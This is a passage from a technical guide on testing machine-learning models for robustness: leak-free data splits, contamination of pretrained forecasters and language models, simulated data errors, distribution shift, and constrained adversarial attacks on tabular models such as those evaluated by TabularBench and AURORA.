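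Textbooks often warn against a different mistake, rescaling the columns using the whole table before splitting it. In Roth's experiments this changed AUC by no more than 0.005. Choosing columns before the split can be much worse. *Model validation in machine learning* describes a model that scored 93.3 per cent on random labels when the columns were chosen this way. When they were chosen using only training data, it scored 51.7 per cent, about what guessing would give. Roth found little effect in ordinary tables, but an average of 0.018 in tables with many columns relative to rows. The cancellation model has only a few columns, so its developers should worry more about how often they consult the test set.

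### Time series

For the traffic log, a random split puts the readings just before and after most test hours in the training data. Filling in a missing hour between two known ones is much easier than forecasting tomorrow. If the company only wants to repair gaps in old logs, a random split may be suitable. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) notes that random splits can sometimes estimate how well a model does this kind of interpolation, but that many forecasting tasks need test data held out in blocks or taken from a later period.

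The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* tells developers to split sequential data chronologically. If whole batches depend on one another, as they can in a factory, developers may split by batch instead. The card also recommends purge windows, which are stretches of unused data between the training, validation and test periods, but it does not say how long they should be.

The gap between the training and test periods must be at least as long as the forecast. Suppose the company's model predicts traffic for the next 24 hours, and its training period ends at the end of 30 June. The correct answer for a training example from 6 p.m. that day includes traffic up to 6 p.m. on 1 July. If the test starts at midnight, right after the training period, the model has already trained on 18 hours of test answers. A 24-hour gap prevents this overlap.

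A longer gap makes the two periods less similar. If the correlation between readings is multiplied by 0.9 each hour, it is about 0.08 after 24 hours and 0.01 after 44. Real traffic also repeats every day and every week, so no practical gap removes all dependence. But a gap of several months would test an older model than the one the company would use. On the TabReD tables, Cai and Ye found that training on data right up to the test period improved three models by 1.62 per cent on average. The gap should cover any overlap in the answers and match the delay the company expects before a newly trained model goes into use.

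A single test period may also be unusually quiet. Rolling evaluation avoids relying on one period by moving the test forward in steps. The company could train on data up to the end of June and test on July, then train up to the end of July and test on August, and so on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, note that the tester does not have to retrain the model at each step. Keeping the model fixed takes less computation and shows how quickly it goes out of date, while retraining shows how it would perform if the company updated it every month.

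### Forecasters that have already seen the future

A chronological split depends on the developer controlling the training data. A company that buys a pretrained forecaster doesn't have that control. Such a model has learned from large collections of series from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 of these models and found 401 datasets. Only 6 per cent of the datasets had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

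Overlap is hard to spot because people rename and rescale datasets. For example, one dataset in a popular archive is a subset of another with every value divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Aksu and colleagues compared two versions of the forecaster Moirai, one trained on a small part of the evaluation data and the other on none of it. The version trained on some of the evaluation data had an average percentage error 8 points lower on short forecasts and 29 points lower on long ones, and the largest model gained most.

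The exact figures are doubtful because the two versions were trained on different collections of data and the results table lists the same six pairs of numbers under two datasets, probably by mistake. Still, the advantage is large enough to reverse a comparison between forecasters.

A forecasting model can also benefit from information about the test period without having seen the test series. In an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, also described by Meyer and colleagues, a model forecast ridership on the Madrid metro after training on data from buses, trains and roads, but not the metro. Its average error was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period, and 248 when they continued through it, because the other forms of transport reflected what was happening in the city at the time.

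Almost all the training series in Madrid moved together, so Meyer and colleagues also tried a more varied set. They trained small models on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and had them forecast another index, the S&P 500, during the 2020 crash. In one version the seven indices ended in 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. The models trained with the 2020 index data did better in eight of ten runs, and their average error up to 1 May was 190, compared with 217 for the models trained without it. After that date the two versions did about equally well.

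General-purpose language models can have the same advantage when people use them as forecasters. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 120 series of web search trends, using periods before and after their training data ended. The error of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.514 to 0.594, and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 0.606 to 0.681. Prior knowledge is a more likely explanation than the later period being harder to forecast, because the errors of two specialised forecasters that had not trained on the data changed by less than 2 per cent.

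The company can't detect this from low errors, because a regular daily rhythm is easy to predict anyway. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the forecaster briefly on the suspect dataset. If it improves unusually fast while its weights barely change, it has probably seen the data before. The method compares the forecaster with similar models that have not seen the dataset, because any model adapts quickly to easy data. It detected contamination better than ten alternatives, although the researchers had to infer which datasets each model had seen from what developers had published about their training data.

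Meyer and colleagues recommend a simpler safeguard, which is to use only test data from after the latest date in the pretraining data of any model in the comparison. This rules out both direct overlap and the Madrid problem. The telephone company would test on traffic recorded after the supplier finished collecting training data, even if that leaves only a few months of data.

### Text

Near-copies, like the 300 complaints about one mast failure, can also distort a robustness test. Suppose a consumer group publishes a form letter about a price rise, and 400 customers send it in with their own names and account numbers. A random split puts copies in both the training and test data. The sorter learns that the letter's opening sentence means "billing" and gets every test copy right. It will probably pass a typing-error test too, because it can recognise the letter from the remaining words even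 when a few are misspelt. But it may send a complaint about the price rise to the wrong department if the customer wrote it in her own words.

Authors can cause the same problem. If one call-centre agent types up most of the technical faults and always begins "cust. reports", the sorter may learn to recognise the agent's habits instead of what the customer is reporting. The tester can again use a grouped split, keeping all texts from one author, template or incident on the same side. Exact copies are easy to find. The tester can find near-copies by searching for long runs of shared words, but has to compare meaning to find paraphrases.

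Separating all related letters may be impossible. One author may use two templates, each shared with hundreds of other letters, and links like these can join most of the complaints into a single group. The tester then has to choose the separation that matters most for the claim. If the company wants to know how the sorter will handle next year's complaints, a time-ordered split is the natural choice, and the tester can remove from the test set any letters that closely match earlier ones. *Beyond IID* notes that, for tables, splitting by either time or group does not remove the effects of the other.

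If the company builds the sorter on a large language model, separating its own complaints is not enough, because the model may have seen public test texts in pretraining. Li and colleagues describe four ways to look for this:

- An overlap search looks for test texts, or long pieces of them, in the training data.
- An extraction test checks whether the model can reproduce a test text.
- A perplexity test checks whether the model finds a text unusually easy to predict.
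- Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, often by comparing the model with others trained on known data.

The telephone company could carry out few of these. It normally can't search a supplier's training data, and training comparison models is expensive. Low perplexity is weak evidence that a model has seen a particular form letter, since standard phrases are easy to predict anyway. The company's best protection is to test on private complaints written after the model's training data ends. If the supplier trains on texts its customers submit, the test set is safe to use only once, so the company should check for this too.

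### Counting independent test cases

Test cases may depend on one another even when the split correctly separates the test data from the training data. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) discusses models that identify drones from radio recordings. Researchers often cut each recording into many segments, but the bias and variance of the score depend on the number of independent recordings.

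For hourly errors, the loss of evidence is easy to calculate if the correlation falls by the same factor ρ with each further hour. The design effect from the first section then adds up to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so the effective number of cases is approximately

n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Suppose the company counts a forecast as correct if it is within 10 per cent of the actual traffic, and the forecaster is correct in 90 per cent of 1,000 test hours. If the hours were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 2 percentage points. If correct and incorrect hours come in runs, with ρ = 0.9, the effective number of hours is about 53, as in the earlier example, and the margin grows to about 8 points.

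The true accuracy could then plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 98 per cent, and that range is itself rough, because 53 cases at 90 per cent accuracy contain only about five errors. The company would need about 19,000 test hours, or more than two years of traffic, to get back to a margin of 2 points. A purge window does not help, because it separates the training period from the test period but does not make the test hours less dependent on one another.

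Cross-validation has a related problem even when the rows are independent. Its rounds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent of each other. Roth found that the usual 95 per cent interval calculated from these scores contained the true value only 55 per cent of the time. Using the standard deviation of the scores without dividing it by √k gave a wider interval and raised this to about 87 per cent.

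### The methods in the draft standard

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes four ways to divide a dataset for cross-validation. In a holdout split, the tester divides the data once into a training part and a test part. In leave-one-out validation, the tester trains the model on all cases but one, tests it on that case, and repeats this for every case. The other two are stratified and ordinary k-fold validation. The draft includes neither a time-ordered nor a grouped method.

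| Method in the draft | One row per customer | Repeated customers, new ones in use | Hourly traffic | Complaints with shared sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Suitable | Only if each customer stays on one side | Only if the test part comes later | Only if related texts stay together |
| Leave-one-out | Suitable but slow | Leaks | Leaks from neighbouring hours | Leaks |
| Stratified k-fold | Suitable, especially for rare outcomes | Leaks unless the tester adds groups | Leaks | Leaks unless the tester adds groups |
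| K-fold | Suitable | Leaks unless the tester adds groups | Leaks | Leaks unless the tester adds groups |

ISO also suggests the bootstrap, in which the tester draws rows at random, allowing repeats, to create new training sets. If each row covers a single hour, this scrambles the order of the traffic log.

The draft's advice on interpreting results is riskier than its short list of methods. It treats similar scores across folds as a sign that a model is robust. But if every fold contains customers who also appear in the training data, the scores can be high and steady even if the model would fail on new customers. The draft does warn that cross-validation gives only a rough estimate.

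The draft still allows testers to use better splits, because the holdout method does not specify where to divide the data. Testers must also document and justify how they acquired their data. For the traffic forecaster, that record should give the date when training ended, the length of the gap and the number of test periods. For the cancellation model and the complaint sorter, it should say whether any customer, author or template appears on both sides of the split.

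## Testing models on tables

Once the data is divided, a tester can damage the test rows. Accidental damage to a table usually leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, if a clerk forgets to enter a customer's bill, that doesn't change whether the customer cancels. The tester can therefore keep the original answers, score the model on clean and damaged copies of the same rows, and report the drop in performance.

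*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines 35 types of errors and warning signs, from blank cells to duplicate rows. A tester should start with the ones that occur in the company's own records. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) simulates errors by setting their type, rate (the share of cells affected) and mechanism, which determines where in the table they fall. The mechanism can matter as much as the rate, but it is easy to overlook.

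### Missing values

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms for missing values:

- Values are missing completely at random if blanks have nothing to do with the data, for example because a server loses one record in fifty.
- Values are missing at random, despite the name, if the chance of a blank depends on another column. Shop staff might often skip the bill for business contracts.
- Values are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself. An old billing program might be unable to store amounts above €100.

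Suppose the telephone company fills each blank with the average bill, €60. The resulting error depends on why the bills are missing, even if the share of blanks is the same. If the server lost the bills at random, the filled values are right on average. If the old program lost them, every filled value is at least €40 too low. A cancellation model that has learned that customers with large bills tend to leave will then fail to flag those customers.

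*When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026) simulates random loss by blanking each test value with a probability of 30 per cent. To simulate loss that depends on the value, it blanks the numbers above the 70th percentile of their column. *MIRRAMS* (2025) instead blanks one group of columns at random, then calculates the chance of a blank in the remaining columns from both the visible and the missing values. Both papers call their value-dependent test "missing not at random", so a tester should report the method as well as the name. *MIRRAMS* also sets different rates of missing values for the training and test data. A model trained on a table with many blanks may cope with them better than one trained on complete rows.

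Missing values can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Data Language Models* (2026), which promotes a rival to XGBoost, the tree-based model from the previous section, blanked random test values in 15 datasets and filled them with column averages. XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.924 with no blanks to 0.642 when 70 per cent of the values were blank. XGBoost can handle blanks without filling them, so the drop reflects the filling method as well as the model.

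A blank cell removes information, so some loss of performance is unavoidable. To find out how much, the tester can train a second model without the blanked column. If the original model does worse with that column blank than the second model does without it, the original is handling blanks badly.

To choose a realistic mechanism, a tester can study errors that the company has already found. Chandler and colleagues tested a program that infers the mechanism from a record of which cells are wrong. For numerical columns, it was right in 94 per cent of cases when the errors were completely random, 99 per cent when they depended on another column, and 73 per cent when they depended on the column itself. This last mechanism is the hardest to recognise, and it also makes filling with averages most misleading.

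Missing values can also be disguised by codes, and Bhadauria and colleagues give "Unknown" and −99 as examples. If the company's software writes −99 for a missing bill, a program that looks for blank cells will miss it, and a decision tree will group the customer with those who have very low bills. Testers can simulate this by replacing real values with the codes the company's systems use.

### Other ordinary damage

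A bill recorded in cents instead of euros is 100 times too large. *Out in the Wild* (Papastergios and Gounaris, 2025) simulates such errors by multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000. A decision tree treats all bill amounts above its highest threshold alike, which limits the damage, but a model that multiplies the bill by a weight may give an absurdly confident answer. The tester should try both scattered errors and a whole batch in the wrong unit, because one faulty import can affect every row.

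**Unseen categories.** When the company launches a new type of contract, its name is not in the model's training data. A tester could insert an invented name into the test rows, but this only shows whether the software can process it, because no customers with that contract exist. A better test is to remove all customers with one existing contract type from the training data, then test the model on them. Some software stops with an error when given an unknown category. Other software encodes the category as a row of zeros and makes a prediction anyway, so the problem is harder to notice.

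**Swapped columns.** If a new export lists the columns in a different order and the software reads them by position, the model may read the monthly bill as the number of months. The tester can swap two columns and check that the software rejects the file. When the column names move with the data, the order should not affect the predictions, and the tester can count how many change. *TRL-Bench* (2026) shuffled columns in this way and compared how models represented the rows internally. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, was almost unaffected. TabTransformer, a neural network that learns a position for each column, was the least stable. But *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found components that depend on column order in TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, so the shuffle test is still worthwhile for them. Values can also land in the wrong field of a single row, which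 a tester can simulate by swapping cells within rows.

Fields in a table can be out of date. For example, a customer may have called the help desk four times this week while the table still shows last month's count. If the company keeps old copies of its table, the tester can reproduce this problem by replacing current values with earlier ones. The tester should report accuracy separately for customers whose true values have changed, as well as overall, because a large drop for them may barely change the overall score. If they make up 5 per cent of customers and the model's accuracy on them falls from 80 to 40 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

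tab_err, the software that Chandler and colleagues use to create errors, can insert wrong units, blanks, typing errors and values of the wrong type. Testers should add each error at several rates, as *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) did at 10, 20 and 30 per cent of cells.

If a company cleans its data before giving it to the model, the test should include the cleaning. In Chandler and colleagues' experiments, an automatic cleaner found about 65 per cent of the wrong cells and flagged about 0.7 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 cells were wrong, the cleaner would miss about 350 errors and replace about 60 correct values.

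TabPFN and TabICL need a further test that damages the labelled rows and the new rows separately. TabPFN learned from more than 100 million artificial tables, and it makes predictions by reading the company's labelled rows together with the new ones, without further training. Papastergios and Gounaris damaged 67 datasets and measured how much TabPFN's internal representations of the rows changed. The representations of undamaged rows changed too. Keeping the labelled rows clean usually reduced the changes, and it helped most with errors in categories. The study gives a reason for this separate testing, although it measured representations rather than wrong predictions.

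### Two kinds of shift

Researchers distinguish two main kinds of distribution shift in tables. One is a change in the mix of inputs, which they call covariate shift or X-shift. Suppose the cancellation model is right about 95 per cent of contract customers and 75 per cent of prepaid ones. At first 80 per cent of customers have contracts, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91 per cent. The company then buys its rival, and the share with contracts falls to 40 per cent. Accuracy drops to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 75 = 83 per cent, although customers of each type behave as before.

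The relation between the inputs (X) and the outcome (Y) can change instead. This is called concept shift, or Y|X-shift. Suppose that among 1,000 customers, 100 call the help desk often, and 60 of these cancel. Of the other 900, 45 cancel. A model that predicts that frequent callers will cancel and everyone else will stay is right about 60 + 855 = 915 customers. Then the only competitor with good coverage closes. Customers call as often as before, but only 30 of the frequent callers now cancel, so the model is right about 30 + 855 = 885.

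The two kinds need different remedies. If the mix has changed, the old model may still make the best possible prediction for each customer. If the relation has changed, a new model could do better. In the second example, predicting that everyone will stay would be right 925 times. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measure the possible improvement as relative regret:

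relative regret = (error of the old model on the new population ÷ lowest achievable error there) − 1

The old model is wrong about 11.5 per cent of customers and the better rule about 7.5 per cent, so the relative regret is 11.5/7.5 − 1, or 53 per cent. The performance drop alone would not reveal this regret. The drop was eight points in the first example, where retraining might achieve nothing, and only three in the second.

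### TableShift and WhyShift

Two collections of test problems from 2023 shaped research on distribution shift in tables. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) gathered 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. For each task, they held back a distinct part of the population for testing. For example, models predicting whether Americans would vote were trained on data from other regions and tested on data from the South. They compared 19 methods, including tree-based models, neural networks and methods designed to withstand shift.

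The best tuned tree-based model's performance drop ranged from 1.3 points when predicting income in a different region to 34.5 points when predicting students' answers in different schools. Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks with a statistically significant drop, so their results can't show how often shifts reduce performance. No method consistently beat the ordinary tree-based models. Methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller drops, but mainly because they scored worse under normal conditions, so a tester who reported only the drop would have rated them too highly.

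Across all tasks and models, accuracy before the shift correlated with accuracy after it, with a coefficient of 0.81. Accuracy also tended to drop more where the share of positive outcomes had changed more, with a correlation of 0.71.

WhyShift, the collection that Liu and colleagues built, was designed to separate the two kinds of shift. It includes census data, taxi trips and traffic accidents, mostly with one place for training and another for testing. To separate the effects, the team compared the two populations on the kinds of people found in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of a given kind of person in the old and new populations, the comparison gives that kind a weight proportional to

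p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is small if the kind of person is rare in either population. Once the mix is the same in both populations, any remaining difference in performance suggests that the relation has changed.

The accuracy of an income model trained on Californians fell by 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and the researchers attributed 89 per cent of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and income. Changes of this kind were the main cause in most of the 169 pairs of populations with drops of more than eight points, though the paper gives the share as 80 per cent in one passage and 87.2 per cent in another.

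Liu and colleagues suggest that the reason is missing columns. A picture of a cat contains nearly everything needed to recognise the cat, but a census row leaves out local wages and the cost of living, and the telephone company's table has no column for competitors' prices. A tester can't imitate a change in an unrecorded cause by editing the recorded columns.

TableShift and WhyShift seem to disagree about whether a model that scores well before a shift will also score well afterwards. In WhyShift, scores in California explained only 19 per cent of the variation in scores in Puerto Rico, but the figure was 84 per cent when only the mix of ages changed. Part of the disagreement between the papers may come from the way TableShift combined tasks. An easy task tends to stay easier than a hard one after a shift, which raises the overall correlation. That doesn't help a company choose between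 models for one task, so the WhyShift result is more relevant to that choice.

The link that TableShift found with the share of positive outcomes does not show which kind of shift is responsible, because a change in either the relation or the mix can alter that share. In the example, only the relation changed when the competitor closed, and cancellations fell from 105 to 75 per 1,000.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025) expanded the WhyShift study to eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations and 45 methods. Changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes were again the most common, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the details of the robustness method. A company that expects a shift is therefore likely to gain more from collecting some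 outcomes from the new population than from buying a "robust" algorithm. In the original WhyShift study, even a small validation set from the new population was very useful.

### Pretrained models under shift

Pretrained models for tables still perform worse when the data distribution shifts. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including four versions of TabPFN and two of TabICL, on three TableShift tasks and reported average drops in AUC from 0.003 to 0.060. The models did worst at predicting high lead levels in children's blood when the household poverty level changed. Models that scored higher before the shift generally scored higher afterwards too, but none was consistently more robust than the others.

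The study also compares models pretrained on real tables with models pretrained on artificial ones. This comparison is unreliable because the study puts TabFM, a Google model, in the "real" group but describes TabFM's training data as artificial. The team also didn't run ordinary tree-based models alongside the pretrained ones, so the study can't show which type withstands shift better.

The drops look small next to those in TableShift, but the two studies used different measures. On HELOC, a task about repaying home loans, the best tree-based model in TableShift lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The share of people who repay differs greatly between the two HELOC populations. AUC measures only how well the model ranks people, while accuracy also depends on where the lender sets the cut-off for predicting repayment. A model can still rank people well but make many wrong decisions with an old cut-off.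 The company should therefore test the decision it will make, such as who gets a discount.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose a warning system for pretrained models that needs no outcomes for the new customers. It works in four steps:

1. The company sets aside some old customers whose outcomes it knows.
2. It briefly retrains the last part of the model with two goals: to stay right about these old customers, and to contradict the model's own earlier predictions for a batch of new ones.
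3. If the new customers resemble the old ones, the goals conflict, and the error on the old customers stays high. If the new customers are very different, the model can meet both goals, and that error falls.
4. The company repeats the procedure with batches it knows to be normal. It raises an alarm if the error for the new batch is lower than nearly all of the normal results.

On 14 datasets, some of which came from images, the system matched or beat 15 other detectors at finding harmful shifts. It also best balanced catching harmful shifts with ignoring harmless ones. If the company sets the alarm to go off for the lowest share α of normal results and uses K normal batches, the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With α = 0.05 and K = 99, the limit is 6 per cent. This limit holds only if the company fixes all settings in advance, so it does not cover the main results, for which the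 researchers chose one setting using data they knew had shifted.

The system also can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same. When the competitor closed, the new rows looked just like the old ones, so no method could have detected the change without outcome data. WhyShift suggests that such changes cause most large drops in performance, so the company should keep checking predictions against real cancellations even if no alarm goes off.

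Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of TabPFN that its developers had pretrained on changing artificial data to make it withstand drift. It scored 1.4 points lower on average than the ordinary version on shifted data, and every shift that had harmed the ordinary version harmed this one too.

### What a manipulator can change

Some customers have a reason to change the data in their own row. If the telephone company offers a discount to everyone the model flags as likely to cancel, a customer who plans to stay can gain by appearing likely to leave. To measure how well the model resists this, the tester searches for changes to rows that cause the model to misclassify them.

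In image tests, researchers usually allow any change within a small numerical distance of the original. If every pixel changes only slightly, a person still sees the same picture, so the correct answer stays the same. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, explains why this approach fails for tables. Changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single cell but describes a riskier applicant, so a model that then refuses the loan may be right.

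A distance limit can also rule out easy changes. Software often encodes a category as a separate column of zeros and ones for each possible value. Switching from a yearly to a monthly contract then changes two cells by 1 each, a distance of √2 (about 1.41). A test with a limit of 0.5 would exclude this change, although a customer can make it in minutes.

Testers therefore need feature constraints, the rules that a realistic row must obey. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four types: fields that the manipulator can't change, upper and lower limits, data types (such as whole numbers or categories), and relations between columns. A change δ to a row x is allowed if

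‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies all the constraints

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. The constraints for the cancellation model might look like this:

| Column | Can the customer change it? | Valid values | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with the company | Only by waiting | Whole numbers from 0 | Limits total charges |
| Contract type | Yes | The official list | Affects the monthly bill |
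| Monthly bill | By changing plan | Prices the company charges | Adds to total charges |
| Total charges | Only through the bills | 0 or more | Sum of all bills so far |
| Calls to the help desk | Yes | Whole numbers from 0 | None |

A customer who has paid €40 a month for ten months has total charges of €400. If a search changes the total to €380, the tester can discard the row or recalculate the total from the bills. Discarding is simpler, but discarding wastes much of the search when columns are closely linked. Simonetto and colleagues recalculate linked values when the constraint gives a formula for them.

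A customer is also unlikely to make a change that costs more than it saves. Suppose the discount is worth €120 a year. Three calls to the help desk take half an hour, while a monthly contract costs an extra €180 a year. Both changes are valid, but only the calls make sense for someone who wants to save money. Simonetto and colleagues mention earlier work that weighs the cost of changing each feature against the gain, but their own experiments use numerical distance. For the telephone company, a limit in euros would be more informative.

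### Measuring resistance to manipulation

The usual result of an attack test is robust accuracy, the share of cases the model still gets right after the search for harmful changes. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid row produced by the search as a failed attack, so robust accuracy depends on the quality of the search.

On a dataset of phishing web addresses, TabTransformer had an accuracy of 93.6 per cent before any attack. An earlier attack that follows the slope of the model's error reduced this to 91.9 per cent, while the researchers' improved version reduced it to 10.9 per cent. On botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers), even the improved version had no effect on any of five neural networks. The researchers then combined it with a slower search that tries many variations and keeps the best. This combination, called Constrained Adaptive Attack, was the most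 effective method in 17 of 20 settings.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used the combined attack in *Tabular Bench* to compare more than 200 neural networks of five designs: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. They trained some normally and others by adversarial training, which includes manipulated rows with their correct answers in the training data. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the five designs, in per cent, before the team added artificial training data.

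| Dataset | Columns | Constraints on relations | Clean, normal training | Attacked, normal training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8 | 0.0–95.3 | 0.2–97.1 |
| Credit applications | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5 | 0.0–53.6 | 0.0–70.3 |
| Malicious software | 24,222 | 7 | 93.0–99.0 | 93.0–97.0 | 92.0–99.0 |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4 | 8.9–58.0 | 56.2–91.8 |
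| Intensive-care survival | 186 | 31 | 72.3–79.8 | 5.3–60.9 | 45.2–66.6 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy here. In predicting intensive-care survival, TabNet had the highest clean accuracy after normal training (79.8 per cent) but the lowest robust accuracy (5.3 per cent). On botnet traffic, the combined attack reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero, although the slope-based attack alone had produced no successful adversarial examples.

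Adversarial training often helped. For example, it raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy on credit applications from 7.9 to 70.3 per cent. But it can also severely reduce clean accuracy, which for TabNet fell from 96.0 to 0.2 per cent on botnet traffic. A tester should therefore measure clean accuracy again after applying any defence.

Among normally trained models, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between resistance to attacks that ignored the constraints and resistance to attacks that obeyed them. A company that chose its model using an unconstrained attack could easily pick one that is vulnerable to constrained attacks.

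He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, ask how noticeable a manipulation is as well as how often it succeeds. They tested five attacks on four types of model and eleven datasets, assuming that the attacker knew everything about the model. They use four measures of how noticeable a change is:

- Proximity is the distance between the old and new rows.
- Sparsity is the number of columns changed.
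- Deviation measures how unusual the new row is compared with the rest of the data.
- Sensitivity measures how much the attack alters columns that normally vary little.

These measures are useful to a company whose staff review suspicious records, but they can't replace the constraints. A changed date of birth can score well on all four measures even though the customer can't change it.

Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, reports that small, structured changes to test rows also considerably reduced the accuracy of pretrained models, including TabPFN and TabICL, on tasks from finance, security and health care. Manipulated rows created with pretrained models also caused errors in random forests and XGBoost. Replacing some of the labelled rows in a pretrained model's input with manipulated ones made the model more resistant without any retraining.

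### AURORA

TabularBench covers only neural networks. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that can also test tree-based models because four of its five attack methods need only the model's outputs. Its main innovation is to give less weight to attacks that produce unrealistic rows.

AURORA first checks the categories. If software has encoded a category as columns of zeros and ones, exactly one of these must be 1. A row with two protocols, no protocol or a protocol value of 0.4 is invalid. The tool then measures the distance between the original and changed rows, combining the usual straight-line distance for scaled numbers with the number of category cells that differ. It compares the distance with a threshold:

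T = 2C + the sum of |median| over all numerical columns

where C is the number of category columns. Each category counts for 2 because switching it changes two cells. If a distance exceeds the threshold, AURORA adds a penalty to it for each invalid category. With x as the amount by which the final distance exceeds T, the weight is:

- 1 if x = 0
- 1 − 0.9x/T if x is above 0 and at most T
- T / (20(x − T/2)) if x is greater than T

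With a threshold of 10 and a distance of 12, x is 2 and the weight is 1 − 0.9 × 2/10 = 0.82. If an attack at that distance changed half of the model's predictions, AURORA would report 41 per cent instead of 50. At a distance of 30, x is 20 and the weight falls to 10/(20 × 15), or about 0.03.

Silva and colleagues tried the tool on a model that detects network intrusions. The model, a set of gradient-boosted trees called CatBoost, used four columns: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. It was 99.3 per cent accurate on the 1,000 clean rows in the test. A2PM, an attack that preserves the structure of tables, reduced its accuracy to 11.3 per cent in less than a second.

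Without constraints, HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8 per cent of predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into cells that should contain 0 or 1. The median distance was 147, far above the threshold of about 4, so AURORA reduced the rate to 0.12 per cent. With constraints, the attack changed 42.9 per cent of predictions, and AURORA left that figure unchanged.

Ignoring constraints can therefore make a model look too weak, if the tester counts impossible rows as successful attacks, or too strong, if the tester rejects or discounts those rows and tries no better attacks. AURORA also combines its results into a score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the intrusion detector scored 73 against the unconstrained attacks and a more credible 13 against the constrained ones.

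AURORA's standard score averages all attacks, including one that never fooled the model. The score was 65 for the constrained attacks, and adding more ineffective attacks would raise it further, so a tester concerned about manipulation should report the worst case.

The threshold depends on how the columns are scaled. Silva and colleagues use normalised medians but don't specify how they normalise them. Suppose a table has two category columns and one numerical column, the monthly bill. Bills range from €10 to €310, with a median of €40, a mean of €60 and a standard deviation of €50. An attack raises one bill from €40 to €290 and changes nothing else.

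| Scaling of the bill | Scaled median | Threshold | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 at the minimum to 1 at the maximum | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | −0.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.88 |

The same change gets full weight under one scaling and 12 per cent less under the other. If a table has only numerical columns and the tester subtracts each column's median, the threshold is zero and every attack gets a weight of zero.

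In the intrusion study, the two category columns contributed 4 to a threshold of about 4.03, so the numerical columns contributed almost nothing. An attack could replace both the protocol and the connection state at full weight. AURORA's validity checks cover each category column separately, so they would not detect a protocol and a state that never occur together. They also don't show whether the altered traffic would still do what the intruder wanted.

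The published results are consistent with giving all of an attack's successful rows the same weight, calculated from the median distance. If 60 per cent of those rows are realistic and 40 per cent are absurd, all of them can count in full. If the shares are reversed, even the realistic rows can lose nearly all their weight. For one attack, the paper reports a weighted rate of 10.2 per cent and an unweighted rate of 9.4 per cent, but the formula can't produce a weighted rate above the unweighted one. The detailed counts support the 9.4 per cent figure.

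A tester can avoid most of these problems by checking every row against the full list of constraints, including relations between columns, and discarding any invalid rows before calculating robust accuracy. AURORA's weights can then serve as a secondary measure, if the tester fixes the scaling in advance and reports it.

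## Testing models on time series

A wrong cell in a table normally affects the prediction for one customer, but a wrong reading in a time series can affect many predictions. If the telephone company's traffic forecaster uses the past week of the hourly log and makes a new forecast every hour, one wrong reading is used in 168 forecasts before it drops out of the window.

### Failures that come from order

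| Failure | Example in the traffic log | How a tester can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The log loses three hours of readings | Remove a continuous stretch |
| Stuck sensor | A meter repeats its last value all afternoon | Hold one value constant |
| Drifting sensor | A meter reads slightly higher every week | Add an offset that grows |
| Spike | A restart produces one enormous reading | Change a single point by a large amount |
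| Clock error | A server misses the change to summer time | Move a stretch by an hour |
| Changed sampling rate | After an update, a meter reports every 15 minutes | Stretch or compress part of the series |
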